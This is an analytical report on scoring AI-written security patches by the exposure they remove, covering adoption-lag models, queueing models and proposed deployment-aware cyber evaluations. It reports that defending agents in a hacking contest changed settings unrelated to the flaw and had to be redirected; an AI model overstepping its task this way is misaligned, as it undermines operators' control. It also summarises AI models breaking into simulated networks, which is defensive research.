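Let r be the day of the fixed release and x the day attackers first have a working exploit, both counted from disclosure. A machine that installs the fix on day d is exposed for d − x days, or not at all if d comes before x. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses the same quantity in a simulation of company networks.

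To average over machines, assume that every unpatched machine has the same chance of installing the fix each day, however long it has already waited. The survival curve is then exponential. The share of machines still unpatched t days after the release is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean adoption lag in days. Exposure is the area under the curve from day x onwards, and there are two cases:

- If the exploit comes first (r ≥ x), every machine is exposed for r − x days before the release and for another m days on average after it. Exposure is (r − x) + m.
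- If the release comes first (r < x), some machines install the fix before the exploit exists. The share that have not is e^(−(x − r)/m), and they take another m days on average. Exposure is m·e^(−(x − r)/m).

The score is 1 − (exposure with the AI system ÷ exposure without it).

### A worked example

Suppose attackers have an exploit on day 5. Programmers would take 20 days to write the fix, an AI system would take one, and the maintainers release the fix the day it is written. For adoption, this example uses the baseline from *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), which assumes that half of all machines have the fix after 100 days. That makes m about 144 days (100 ÷ ln 2).

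With the slow fix, exposure is 15 + 144 = 159 days. With the fast one, it is 144 × e^(−4/144), or 140 days. Writing the fix 19 days sooner removes 12% of the exposure. If programmers still took 20 days but machines installed the fix five times faster, exposure would be 15 + 28.8 = 43.8 days, or 72% less.

| Mean adoption lag | Exposure, fix on day 20 | Exposure, fix on day 1 | Removed by the faster fix |
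|---|---|---|---|
| 144 days | 159 days | 140 days | 12% |
| 28.8 days | 43.8 days | 25.1 days | 43% |
| 3 days | 18 days | 0.8 days | 96% |

The last row could describe a self-updating browser. An AI system that writes the same diff for both products scores 96% on the browser and 12% on the slow product.

The percentages exaggerate the difference, though. The faster fix saves 19 days of exposure per machine on the slow product and 17 on the browser. It scores higher on the browser mainly because the browser has so little other exposure. If the exploit arrived on day 50 instead, the faster fix would remove more than 99% of the browser's exposure, but that exposure would be only about 12 seconds per machine. A score should therefore come with the number of days saved.

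The example also assumes that nobody has written a fix by the day of disclosure. Lohn and Jackson cite a study in which 78% of flaws already had one. For those flaws, r is 0 and exposure is 139 days, which an AI system can't shorten by writing fixes faster after disclosure. Averaged over all flaws, exposure is 143.5 days with slow fix-writing and 139.3 with fast, so the saving from faster fix-writing falls from 12% to 3%. The saving from fivefold faster adoption rises from 72% to 80%, because adoption accounts for more of the delay.

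### Wrong fixes and machines that never patch

A wrong fix doesn't reduce exposure. If maintainers catch every wrong fix in review and still write their own by day 20, the analyst can multiply the saving by the share of fixes that are correct. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the developer's test on 60.7% of the flaws in the benchmark by Le and colleagues. At that rate, a saving of 12% becomes 7%.

Multiplying gives too high a score if the maintainers release some wrong fixes. Suppose they release a wrong fix on day 1, notice the mistake and release the right one on day 40. Exposure is then 35 + 144 = 179 days, which is 20 days longer than if they had waited for the programmers. With these numbers, using the AI system reduces exposure only if more than 51% of its fixes are correct. If 60.7% are correct, exposure falls by about 2%.

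The measured exposure of machines that never get the fix grows for as long as anyone keeps counting, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off and state it. The table uses one year, so these machines get 360 days of exposure.

| Improvement | Saving if every machine eventually patches | Saving if 10% never do |
|---|---|---|
| Faster fix, 144-day mean lag | 12% | 9% |
| Fivefold faster adoption, slow fix | 70% | 55% |
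| Faster fix, 3-day mean lag | 96% | 30% |

The browser's score falls the most. Most of its users are exposed so briefly that the 10% who never update account for nearly all the remaining exposure. With a longer cut-off, all three savings in the right-hand column would be even lower.

### Lohn and Jackson's model

The formula treats the dates of the fix and the exploit as known. Lohn and Jackson, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), instead modelled how those dates vary from flaw to flaw. Their three-part model covers only the 22% of flaws that had no fix at disclosure.

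1. **Patch development.** The share of flaws with a patch by day t is F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57). This is a Weibull distribution. Because the exponent 0.57 is below 1, a patch is most likely to appear soon after disclosure, and the daily chance falls the longer the flaw has waited. Half of the flaws have a patch within about 10 days, but the mean is 29.
2. **Deployment.** The share of machines that have installed a patch t days after its release is G(t) = 1 − e^(−t/144), the same exponential as in the worked example.
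3. **Exploit development.** The share of flaws with a working exploit by day t is E(t) = 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t). The power of t makes the share rise quickly at first and then more slowly, and the last factor keeps it below 100%, since some flaws never get an exploit. By day 50 about half have one.

A machine can install a patch only after someone has written it, so the first two delays have to be added. The share of machines patched by day t is

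P(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(s) G(t − s) ds,

where f is the density of F, the rate at which patches appear on day s. For each day s, the integral multiplies the chance that the patch appears then by the share of machines that install it in the remaining t − s days, and adds up the results. The equation printed in the technical paper has the cumulative share F in place of the density f. Taken literally, it would put more than 100% of machines in the patched group within a month. This seems to be only a slip in the notation, because the version with the density reproduces the paper's results.

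The share of machines that attackers could exploit on day t is (1 − P(t)) × E(t). It peaks at 41% on day 55, when 78% of machines are unpatched and 52% of flaws have an exploit. After a year it has fallen to 8.5%.

### What happens when each stage speeds up

Lohn and Jackson then changed the speed of each stage and compared the results on day 100 in their issue brief, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022). The middle column of the table is calculated with their formulas, and the last column gives the change reported in the brief.

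| What speeds up | Machines exposed on day 100 | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | |
| Patches written instantly | 31% | About 20% lower |
| Deployment five times faster | 10% | "400 percent" lower |
| Exploits written instantly | 60% | 60% higher |
| Exploits and patches both written instantly | 50% | 30% higher |
| Exploits written instantly, deployment five times faster | 15% | Not given |

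Faster deployment helps far more than faster patch writing. It also lowers the peak by about 25%, compared with 13% for instant patches. When AI writes both exploits and patches instantly, attackers gain more than defenders. Today many machines get the fix before anyone has written an exploit, and instant exploits remove that head start. Instant patches don't make up for this, because half of the machines haven't installed the patch by day 100.

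The "400 percent" cannot be literal, since exposure cannot fall by more than 100%. It falls from 37% to 10%, a reduction of about 74%. Lohn and Jackson probably meant that it was about four times lower. The brief also says that instant patch writing reduces exposure "twenty times less" than faster deployment, a figure that seems to come from comparing 20% with 400%. Comparing 17% with 74% instead makes the effect only about four times smaller. Deployment still matters more, but by much less than the brief claims. CSET repeats the 400% on its summary page.

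### Inputs that are out of date

The exploit curve is now the most outdated part of the calculation. Lohn and Jackson fitted it to a 2018 study of a public exploit collection and compared it with a 2017 study of a private exploit developer. In Shehada and Qian's Android experiment, the median successful exploit took AI agents 14.3 hours. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a report on a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents. The agents were running code on a victim's machine in under four hours and broke into at least 440 installations in 48 countries. The rows with instant exploits are now more realistic for flaws that attackers want to exploit.

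The curve is also a poor estimate of how many flaws attackers will use. It climbs to about 80% on day 442, but attackers are known to have exploited only about 1% of recent CVEs. The 37% therefore describes machines that someone could attack, whether or not anyone does. The formula makes the curve fall after day 442, but exploits don't disappear once written, so an analyst should hold the curve constant from then on.

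The 144-day adoption lag comes from a 2015 study that did not separate writing a patch from deploying it, so deployment may have been somewhat faster, as Lohn and Jackson acknowledge. Newer measurements range from about 18 days for half of the KEV instances in Qualys' data to a median of 181 days for the Android fixes on Pixel phones, so no single replacement would suit every product. The patch-writing times are from 2017 and are probably too long as well, but they affect the result least.

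Moving the exploit date earlier hardly changes the worked example for slow products. If attackers have an exploit on the day of disclosure instead of day 5, the faster fix still removes 12% of the exposure for those products. For the browser, the reduction falls from 96% to 83%, because some exposure now comes before even the fast fix.

### When fixes have to queue

Both calculations so far assume that each flaw gets attention at once, however many others are waiting, which does not match the experience of the maintainers in Project Glasswing. Cosandal and colleagues' October 2026 model adds a queue. In the model, flaws appear at random, and defenders take some time to discover each one, then patch the discovered flaws in order. Meanwhile, attackers who know about a flaw attract other attackers to it.

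The time a flaw spends in the queue depends on spare capacity. If defenders can patch 1 flaw a day and 0.8 new ones appear, the effective patching rate is 0.2, and a flaw takes 5 days on average from joining the queue to being closed. Adding the time to discovery gives the flaw's average life:

average life = 1/discovery rate + 1/(patching capacity − rate of new flaws).

The number of attacks per flaw has a finite average only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate. The slower of these two rates therefore limits defence. Cosandal and colleagues illustrate this by doubling the abilities of both sides. The table follows their example, with time in days.

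| | Baseline | Both sides improved |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching rate | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average life of a flaw | 9 days | 2.8 days |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | No finite average |

The average flaw now lasts less than a third as long, but the expected number of exploits has no limit. A few flaws stay undiscovered for a long time, and the number of attackers meanwhile multiplies so fast that these few flaws dominate the average. In reality, the number of vulnerable machines would cap the number of exploits.

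This result depends on what "doubling" includes. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers join, from 0.4 to 0.8, but keep the rate at which each one exploits the flaw and leaves at 0.25. Growth is the difference between these rates, so it more than triples. If attackers also worked twice as fast, growth would be 0.30, and the formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw, fewer than before the doubling. This is partly because attackers in the model leave after one success, though a real attacker might well reuse the exploit. The model is therefore better evidence that the bottleneck in defence can shift than that equal progress favours attackers.

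*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) gets a milder result from an earlier queueing model. When the rates of new flaws, attacks and patches all quadruple, successful exploits per day also quadruple, but the distribution of the number of open flaws stays the same. Each flaw is no more likely to be exploited than before, because attacks and patches speed up equally.

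Cosandal and colleagues prove that, when the total of discovery rate and patching capacity is fixed, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. The proof assumes that a unit of discovery takes the same resources as a unit of patching. If AI makes discovery take far fewer resources than patching, the mix that uses the least could be different, but a team whose queue is already growing would gain nothing by finding flaws faster.

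Because of the queue, writing fixes quickly can also be worth more than the exposure formula implies. If writing diffs takes up 5% of the maintainers' time per flaw in the baseline case and an AI system removes that work, capacity rises only from 1 to 1.053. But the effective patching rate rises by about a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.253, because the maintainers had little spare capacity. Expected exploits per flaw fall from 34 to about 18. An overloaded open-source project could see a gain like this if reviewing the AI's diffs didn't use up the time saved. A hospital's IT department would not, because its staff install fixes rather than write them.

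### When publishing the fix starts the race

Lohn and Jackson assume that the delays are independent, meaning that the date of the fix doesn't affect the date of the exploit. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold, and it is false whenever attackers build their exploit from the published fix.

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw privately, no attacker knows about it, and attackers need five days to build an exploit once the fix is public. Exposure is then 144 × e^(−5/144), or 139 days, whether the fix took 1 day to write or 20. Writing the fix faster makes the exposure start earlier but doesn't shorten it, so it helps only if an attacker might find the flaw independently before the fix is released. If attackers are already using the flaw, each day saved in writing the fix reduces every machine's exposure by a day.

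The same arithmetic can be used to work out when finding a hidden flaw makes people safer. If nobody finds the flaw, there is no exposure. If an AI system finds it and the maintainers publish a fix, machines with a mean adoption lag of 144 days face 139 days of exposure. If attackers instead found it first and used it secretly for 300 days before anyone released a fix, total exposure would be 444 days (300 + 144). Finding the flaw therefore reduces expected exposure only if the chance that attackers would otherwise have found it was above 31% (139 ÷ 444). For the browser, the threshold is about 0.2%.

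These thresholds apply if attackers build an exploit for every published fix. If they build exploits for only one fix in ten, the threshold for the slow product falls to about 3%. Even then, AI discovery is much safer for products that update quickly. *Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI flaw-finding will eventually favour defenders, but that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because patches reach users slowly. The calculation supports slow patching as a reason for difficulty, but it can't confirm the dates.

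### One average for unequal machines

Machines don't all have the same chance of getting a fix each day. Suppose half of a product's machines update automatically, with a mean lag of 3 days, and the other half have a mean lag of 285 days. The overall mean is still 144 days, and the faster fix still removes about 11% of the exposure. But half of the machines have the fix by day 10. An analyst who knew only that median and assumed an exponential curve would estimate a mean of 14 days and conclude that the faster fix removes 63%. The formula therefore requires the mean lag across all machines, including the slowest, but the studies usually publish medians.

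Qualys' KEV data shows the same problem. If the share still open fell exponentially and reached 50% on day 18, it would be 3% by day 91 and practically zero after a year. Qualys found 21% still open on day 91 and 9% after a year. Joining its published points with straight lines gives an average of about 70 days open in the first year, compared with 26 for the exponential. Part of the long tail may come from the way Qualys counted, but the day 91 figure is seven times what the exponential predicts.

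Yun and colleagues found a similar pattern in how long open-source projects took to fix flaws after a report. Their data covered 4,410 flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in 260 projects. In the first 64 weeks of data, an exponential curve scored 1.34 on a measure of mismatch where zero is a perfect fit, and a curve that allows for more very long delays scored 0.42. These times end when the project has a fix, so they don't include the time users take to install it. An analyst who has a real survival curve should use the area under it instead of an exponential.

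Some machines also matter more than others. In Faghani's simulation, a compromised system can spread the attack to systems that trust it. He compared doubling the capacity to fix flaws with weakening the links between systems by 60%, in networks where a few hubs have most of the connections. A measure of compromise weighted by each system's importance, where lower is better, ended at 0.66 with the extra capacity, 0.83 with the weaker links, and 0.62 with both. The paper's abstract suggests that weakening the links can work better than adding capacity in such networks, but its table shows the reverse for this case. Faghani did not calibrate the model with data from real companies, so the ranking could differ in practice.

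An attacker needs only one way in, so measuring each flaw separately can understate how many users are exposed. *Critical Vulnerability in Browser Security Metrics* proposed measuring the share of users who have at least one unpatched critical flaw on an average day. This was meant to replace counts of published bugs, which made frequently updated browsers look unsafe. The paper found that around 2010, about 4% of Chrome users had a known critical or high-severity flaw, but 30% did when flaws in the Flash Player plug-in were included.

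Suppose a product has one serious flaw a month on average, and each flaw follows the dates in the worked example. If flaws appear at random and machines patch each one separately, more than 99% of the slow machines have at least one exploitable flaw on a typical day, with or without the faster fixes. For the browser, faster fixes cut that share from 45% to about 3%. Real updates often fix several flaws at once, which would lower the figures for slow machines. But removing 12% of the exposure to each flaw could still leave nearly as many people open to attack as before.

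### When attackers lose interest

The formula also counts every day after day x as equally dangerous. In practice, attackers may rush to use a new exploit and then move on to the next one. Cosandal and colleagues account for this in a second version of their model, in which each attacker attracts fewer others as time passes.

The analyst can give later days less weight in the exposure formula. The table repeats the first worked example, which has the fix on day 20 and a mean adoption lag of 144 days, but with the danger halving at regular intervals after day 5.

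| How quickly the danger fades | Fix on day 1 | Adoption five times faster | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never does | 12% | 72% | 84% |
| Halves every three weeks | 10% | 23% | 53% |
| Halves every week | 8% | 4% | 35% |

If the danger fades within weeks, much of it comes between day 5 and day 20, when there is no fix to install. Faster adoption can't help during that period, and in the last row it reduces exposure less than writing the fix faster does. In this case, making both improvements removes far more exposure than the sum of what each removes alone.

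The last row applies only to flaws that had no fix at disclosure. If 78% of flaws already have a fix by then, and the danger still halves every week, fivefold faster adoption removes about 25% of the exposure, and writing fixes faster removes about 2%.

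## Adding deployment to AI capability assessments

AI developers and government institutes test new models' capabilities around the time of release. Their cyber assessments could report how far a model's fixes reduce exposure, but recent ones concentrate on attack. When they cover defence, they test only whether the model can find a flaw or write a fix.

### What recent assessments measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes six automated cyber tests. They measure how well the model finds flaws, exploits them, or works out what a program does without its source code. In a separate exercise, Astra broke into a browser and an operating system under expert supervision, and OpenAI then asked it for vulnerability reports and patches. The card gives no score for those patches.

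One of the six tests, ExploitBench, covers what an attacker can do once maintainers publish a fix. The model receives the fix for each of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and tries to build an exploit. Astra got full marks, although OpenAI warns that the model may have known some of the flaws from training. The card's cyber chapter doesn't include a matching defensive test, which would measure how quickly the same model could get those fixes onto a set of machines without breaking them.

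OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls helping defenders "a central pillar" of the company's approach to safety, but the cyber capability results it lists are all offensive. In June OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders and reported a score of 85.6% on CyberGym. According to The Decoder, CyberGym measures whether an agent can reproduce known flaws, and the other two benchmarks OpenAI cited measure exploitation and discovery. OpenAI's patching tool still needs a person to approve every change, and none of these scores includes the wait for approval.

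Anthropic has paid some attention to patching. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small Anthropic team worked on finding flaws, patching them and looking for weaknesses in simulated deployed systems. SecurityWeek describes an Anthropic test of how well the newer Claude Opus 5 finds and exploits flaws.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whole attacks. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the systems had only patches from before September 2026 and that no security team was responding.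 AISI therefore measured how well the models attack a network whose patches don't change during the test.

CyberBench, an outside benchmark from Vals AI (2026), comes closer to measuring defence because it tests models on finding and patching security bugs. The top model scored 80.36% in November, at $3.66 and just under 14 minutes per test. The leaderboard lists accuracy, cost and time, but has no data on whether patches get merged or installed.

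The UK's AI minister said two pilot programmes had helped find and patch more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. The total may be a count of installed fixes, which would be better evidence of protection than a benchmark score. But TechRadar gives no installation times or comparison with departments that had no AI help.

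The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats it as uncertain whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more. Assessments can't settle that question if they track an attack through to control of a network but stop tracking a fix once the code is written.

### A contest that also scored uptime

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on defending running machines, where they had to apply fixes as well as write them. The experiment consisted of 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking contests. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full control of its machine, while the attacker had only a network address. The platform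 checked throughout whether each machine's services were still running.

| Result | Team runs, out of 46 | Share (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% (40–68%) |
| Defender also kept full uptime | 11 | 23.9% (14–38%) |
| Defender also had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% (8–28%) |
| Attacker got in | 13 | 28.3% (17–43%) |
| Attacker captured an ordinary user's secret file | 6 | 13.0% (6–26%) |
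| Attacker captured the administrator's secret file | 1 | 2.2% (0–11%) |

The 54.3% is the share of runs in which the defender patched something. Nobody could calculate the share of flaws patched, because Hack The Box doesn't list the flaws in its machines. Defenders were significantly more likely to patch something than attackers were to get in (p = 0.019). The difference was no longer significant when defenders also had to keep full uptime (p = 0.81), or both keep full uptime and keep intruders out (p = 0.21).

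*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on EU cybersecurity law, calls the result "an equilibrium", but the data are too limited to support that description. On the strictest definition of defence, attackers were ahead by 13 percentage points, with a 95% range from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers.

The strictest comparison also favours the attacker, who has to meet only one condition while the defender has to meet three. If the attacker also had to capture a user's file, the success rates would be 13.0% for attack and 15.2% for defence. In 26 of the 39 defence runs that failed the strictest test, no attacker got in, but the defender had either patched nothing or lost some uptime.

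Patching may have caused some of the lost uptime. Uptime fell short of 100% in 14 of the 25 runs in which the defender patched a flaw, compared with 7 of the 21 in which it patched nothing, though with so few runs the difference could be chance. Balassone and colleagues saw defending agents change settings unrelated to the flaw, such as remote login settings, and people sometimes had to redirect them.

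The contest is a useful precedent because a patch had to work on a running machine, and breaking a service lowered the score. But it had no vendors, approvals or maintenance windows, and it used only one 2025 model. Some of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software they tested and recommend. The researchers suggest adding staged patch pipelines and dependency conflicts to later experiments.

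### Test tasks beyond the diff

An assessor could build those complications into a benchmark. Three kinds of task would cover much of the work of getting a written fix deployed.

For a backporting task, the assessor picks a flaw that maintainers fixed in both a new and an old version of their software. The model gets the new version's fix and has to rewrite it for the old one. The assessor then runs the proof-of-concept test and the developer's test on the old version.

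For a dependency task, the model gets an application with a flawed library several levels down in its dependencies, like the clinic's booking app and its text parser. Some projects in between pin the old version, and one breaks with the new version. The model passes if the rebuilt application loads the fixed parser, resists the known attack and still works. Checking only the dependency list could miss a second copy of the old parser.

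In a rollout task, the model manages a simulated fleet. Suppose 1,000 virtual machines need a fix, and a program starts attacking unpatched ones after 48 hours. The fix breaks the 5% of machines that have an old driver, and each takes 10 hours to repair. The test lasts a week.

| What the model does | Machine-hours exposed to attack | Machine-hours offline |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the fix everywhere at once | 0 | 500 |
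| Tries 100 machines, solves the driver problem, does the rest after 24 hours | 0 | 50 |
| Does the same, but waits 72 hours before the rest | 21,600 | 50 |
| Nothing | 120,000 | 0 |

The 24-hour staged rollout is clearly best here, but its first group has to be large enough to include a machine with the old driver. A random group of 100 almost certainly would, whereas a group of ten would miss the problem about 60% of the time. The assessor should vary the faults and the attack time so that a model can't just learn that 24 hours is safe.

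Before seeing any results, the assessor should also decide how bad an hour offline is compared with an hour of exposure. If an hour offline counted as worse than 240 hours of exposure, doing nothing would be better than installing the fix everywhere at once.

AISI could adapt Zero Energy for a similar test, because the systems in it lack the patches released since September. A defending agent could install those patches while GPT-6.2 Astra attacked, and AISI could compare the attacker's success with and without the defender. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to win, so the defender would have a realistic deadline. But both Astra models devised new techniques, so the missing patches might not block their attacks. AISI would also have to correct the router error that gave the attackers more access than AISI intended.

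Model fees would be a small part of the cost. All 23 matches in the contest cost $194, and successful GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy cost a median of $168. Building a realistic fleet and checking that its faults are fair would probably take engineers months.

The main weakness of a simulation is that its designer decides how long people take. If the simulated manager approves every change after three days, the result will include a three-day wait whether or not real managers are that quick. Zero Energy had no real users and none of the old, neglected software that most companies have, and Help Net Security notes that this makes it very unlike most real networks. A simulation is therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how soon a hospital will be safe.

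### Field trials with real teams

A randomised trial could show whether AI help actually gets fixes installed sooner. AI assessors already know the method from offensive testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes uplift studies, controlled trials that compare what people can do with and without access to a model. A defensive version could work like this:

1. Recruit IT teams that already scan their machines, and record their patching speed for three months.
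2. Randomly give half of the teams an AI system that helps with testing and installation. The others carry on as usual, and remain free to patch as fast as they like.
3. For every fixed release in the next six months, record when each affected machine gets the fix and whether it then fails.
4. Compare the survival curves of the two groups, counting every team in its original group even if it stopped using the AI system.

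The trial should randomise whole teams, not individual fixes. If an AI system handled half of a team's fixes, the staff would have more time for the other half, and the trial would understate the benefit. A third group could receive AI-written fixes for the company's own programs but no help with installation. That would test whether writing or installing is the bigger obstacle.

Such a trial needs many teams. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ days, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

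n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

teams, where σ is the standard deviation of exposure from team to team. If σ is 30 days, detecting a 10-day reduction takes about 141 teams per group, while detecting a 20-day reduction takes about 35. The three months of earlier records can reduce these numbers. If a team's earlier and later exposure have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier figure roughly halves the requirement, to 72 teams per group for a 10-day reduction.

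Recruitment and record-keeping would make this by far the most expensive of the designs. If each of 144 teams needed 20 hours of staff time, the total would be 2,880 hours, not counting the expense of the AI system or the analysis. A government could save some of this money by randomising a programme it already plans to run. The UK, for example, intends to build on its two pilots, and could choose at random which departments get AI help first.

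A trial that takes nine months will also usually describe an outdated model. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Companies that volunteer are likely to be better organised than other companies. Because the teams know which group they are in, those with a new AI system may work harder for a while. These problems limit how widely the results apply, but a trial would still give much better evidence of cause and effect than comparing companies that chose to buy an AI system with companies that didn't.

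### Multiplying a benchmark score by adoption curves

The easiest design uses existing data. An analyst takes the share of a model's fixes that are correct, chooses a published adoption curve for a named kind of system, and applies the exposure formula. The analyst then multiplies the correct share by the exposure that a faster fix would remove. This work could take a few days, and an analyst could repeat it for every new model.

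A deployment curve should describe a particular kind of system, such as Pixel phones or company laptops, and include its date and starting point. The analyst also needs a range of assumptions about when attackers will have an exploit.

This method assumes that people install the model's fixes exactly as they installed earlier ones, so it can't show whether AI speeds up installation. It also ignores the harm from wrong fixes that reach users. The flaws in the benchmark may also differ from those in the chosen product. For example, a model that is good at repairing Go programs might be poor at repairing infusion pump software. An assessment should therefore present the result as an estimate under stated assumptions, not as a measurement.

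### A sample results table

An assessment could present these results together. In the fictional example below, a browser, some company servers and some hospital devices all contain the same open-source library. Attackers have an exploit five days after disclosure. The AI system's fix is ready on day 1, and programmers would need until day 20. If maintainers reject the AI system's fix, users wait for the programmers' fix. Brackets show uncertainty ranges.

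| Measure | Browser | Company servers | Hospital devices | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fixes (120 of 200 test flaws) | 60% (53–67%) | Same | Same | The model |
| Fixes merged (45 of 100 submitted) | 45% (36–55%) | Same | Same | Both |
| Days until half have the fix | 2 (1.6–2.6) | 20 (15–25) | 100 (75–125) | The surroundings |
| Days until 90% have the fix | 7 (5–9) | 66 (50–83) | 332 (249–415) | The surroundings |
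| Machines the fix breaks | 0.1% (0.08–0.12%) | 0.8% (0.5–1.3%) | 0% (0–1%) | Both |
| Exposure removed | 43% (33–54%) | 19% (13–28%) | 5% (3–8%) | Both |
| Days of exposure saved per machine | 7.7 (6.0–9.6) | 8.4 (6.6–10.3) | 8.5 (6.7–10.4) | Both |

"The model" includes the agent and its instructions, since these also affect the score. The merge rate depends on both the model and its surroundings, because a maintainer may reject a bad fix or never find time to read a good one. The breakage rate depends on the fix, how varied the machines are, and how carefully staff test.

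The AI system saves about eight days for both the browser and the hospital devices, almost all of it from having 45% of the fixes 19 days sooner. A reader who saw only the percentages could think the system was eight times as useful for the browser, so the last two rows should appear together.

The ranges for correct, merged and faulty fixes reflect only the number of cases, so the range for the devices reaches 1% even though none of the 400 in the example failed. The installation ranges assume that the average adoption lag could be 25% shorter or longer. The ranges in the last two rows combine that uncertainty with the uncertainty about merging, but they are still too narrow because the exploit date is also a guess. The breakage ranges are also too narrow because machines with the same configuration tend to fail together.

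### Objections to counting deployment

Assessments of how well a model protects software can include deployment, because developers already use offensive thresholds that depend on the model's surroundings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one that a model crosses if it gives a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift" beyond what other public tools provide. The same model would provide less uplift if someone released a better public hacking tool. Deployment is still not a property of the model, which is a reason to report the correct-fix rate separately, just as a vaccine's efficacy is reported separately from its uptake.

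Adoption data also go out of date, and organisations are under growing pressure to patch faster. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises them to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. If the average lag on the servers in the sample table fell from 29 days to 10, the exposure removed would rise from 19% to 33% even if the model stayed the same. Assessors can account for this by publishing two results, one using a fixed reference curve to show whether models are improving, and one using the latest curve to estimate how much exposure their fixes remove today.

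A more serious worry is that a speed target would encourage unsafe rollouts. If the score counted only exposure, a vendor could raise it by skipping tests and sending every fix to every machine at once, which is how CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed millions of computers. Listing breakage in a separate row helps only if buyers read that row. It would be safer to count a machine as protected only if it still works normally 30 days after installation. In the 2002 study by Beattie and colleagues, more than half of the problems with patches had been found by then. This rule would delay every result by a month.

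### Averages across unequal organisations

A single score for all organisations would hide large differences between them. Murphy and Stone contrast "leading-edge" companies, which can quickly turn new security research into better defences, with trailing-edge ones. Suppose an AI system removes 40% of the exposure at 100 leading-edge companies with 10,000 machines each, and 4% at 10,000 trailing-edge companies with 20 machines each. If all the machines start with the same exposure, the average reduction is 34% per machine but only about 4% per company. A government that wants to protect small businesses would greatly overestimate the benefit to them if it relied on the per-machine average.

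Assessors should therefore give a separate result for each kind of organisation and state the weights behind any average. This won't help if the data leave out trailing-edge companies. The UK survey that Murphy and Stone cite found that only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Companies without such measures are unlikely to volunteer for a trial of AI patching, and may be just as slow to adopt an AI system as to install fixes.

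### Attackers have practical delays too

The best objection is that adjusting only the defender's score would bias the comparison. A working exploit, like a fix, has no effect until someone deploys it. AISI makes this point about its own results in a passage that Mathur quotes, explaining that a real attacker would also need to get into the network and avoid or outpace any security team.

These delays can greatly change the result. Suppose attackers in the sample table have an exploit on day 5 but need another 25 days to start using it. The exposure the AI system prevents falls from 7.7 days to about one hour on the browser, from 8.4 days to 4.4 on the servers, and from 8.5 days to 7.5 on the hospital devices. The browser hardly benefits because nearly all copies would have had the programmers' fix by day 30 anyway. An assessment that counted exposure from the first working exploit would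 greatly overstate the value of the faster fix for the browser.

Assessors should measure attack and defence at equivalent stages. They could compare correct patches with working exploits, or installed patches with successful break-ins, but they should not compare correct patches with successful break-ins. The choice of stage can greatly change the result. In the contest, attackers got in 28.3% of the time but captured the administrator's file only 2.2% of the time.

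Researchers have already started adjusting assessments of offensive capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates an attacker's chance of success at each step of an attack, with and without AI, then divides the overall chance with AI by the overall chance without it. This ratio leaves out any improvement in defences, while a deployment-adjusted score leaves out any improvement in attackers' abilities.

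An assessor could combine changes in attack success and exposure. Suppose AI makes an attack on an exposed machine 1.5 times as likely to succeed, and the number of attacks per exposed machine stays the same. If exposure falls by the amounts in the sample table, successful attacks would fall by about 15% on the browser but rise by 21% on the company servers and 42% on the hospital devices.
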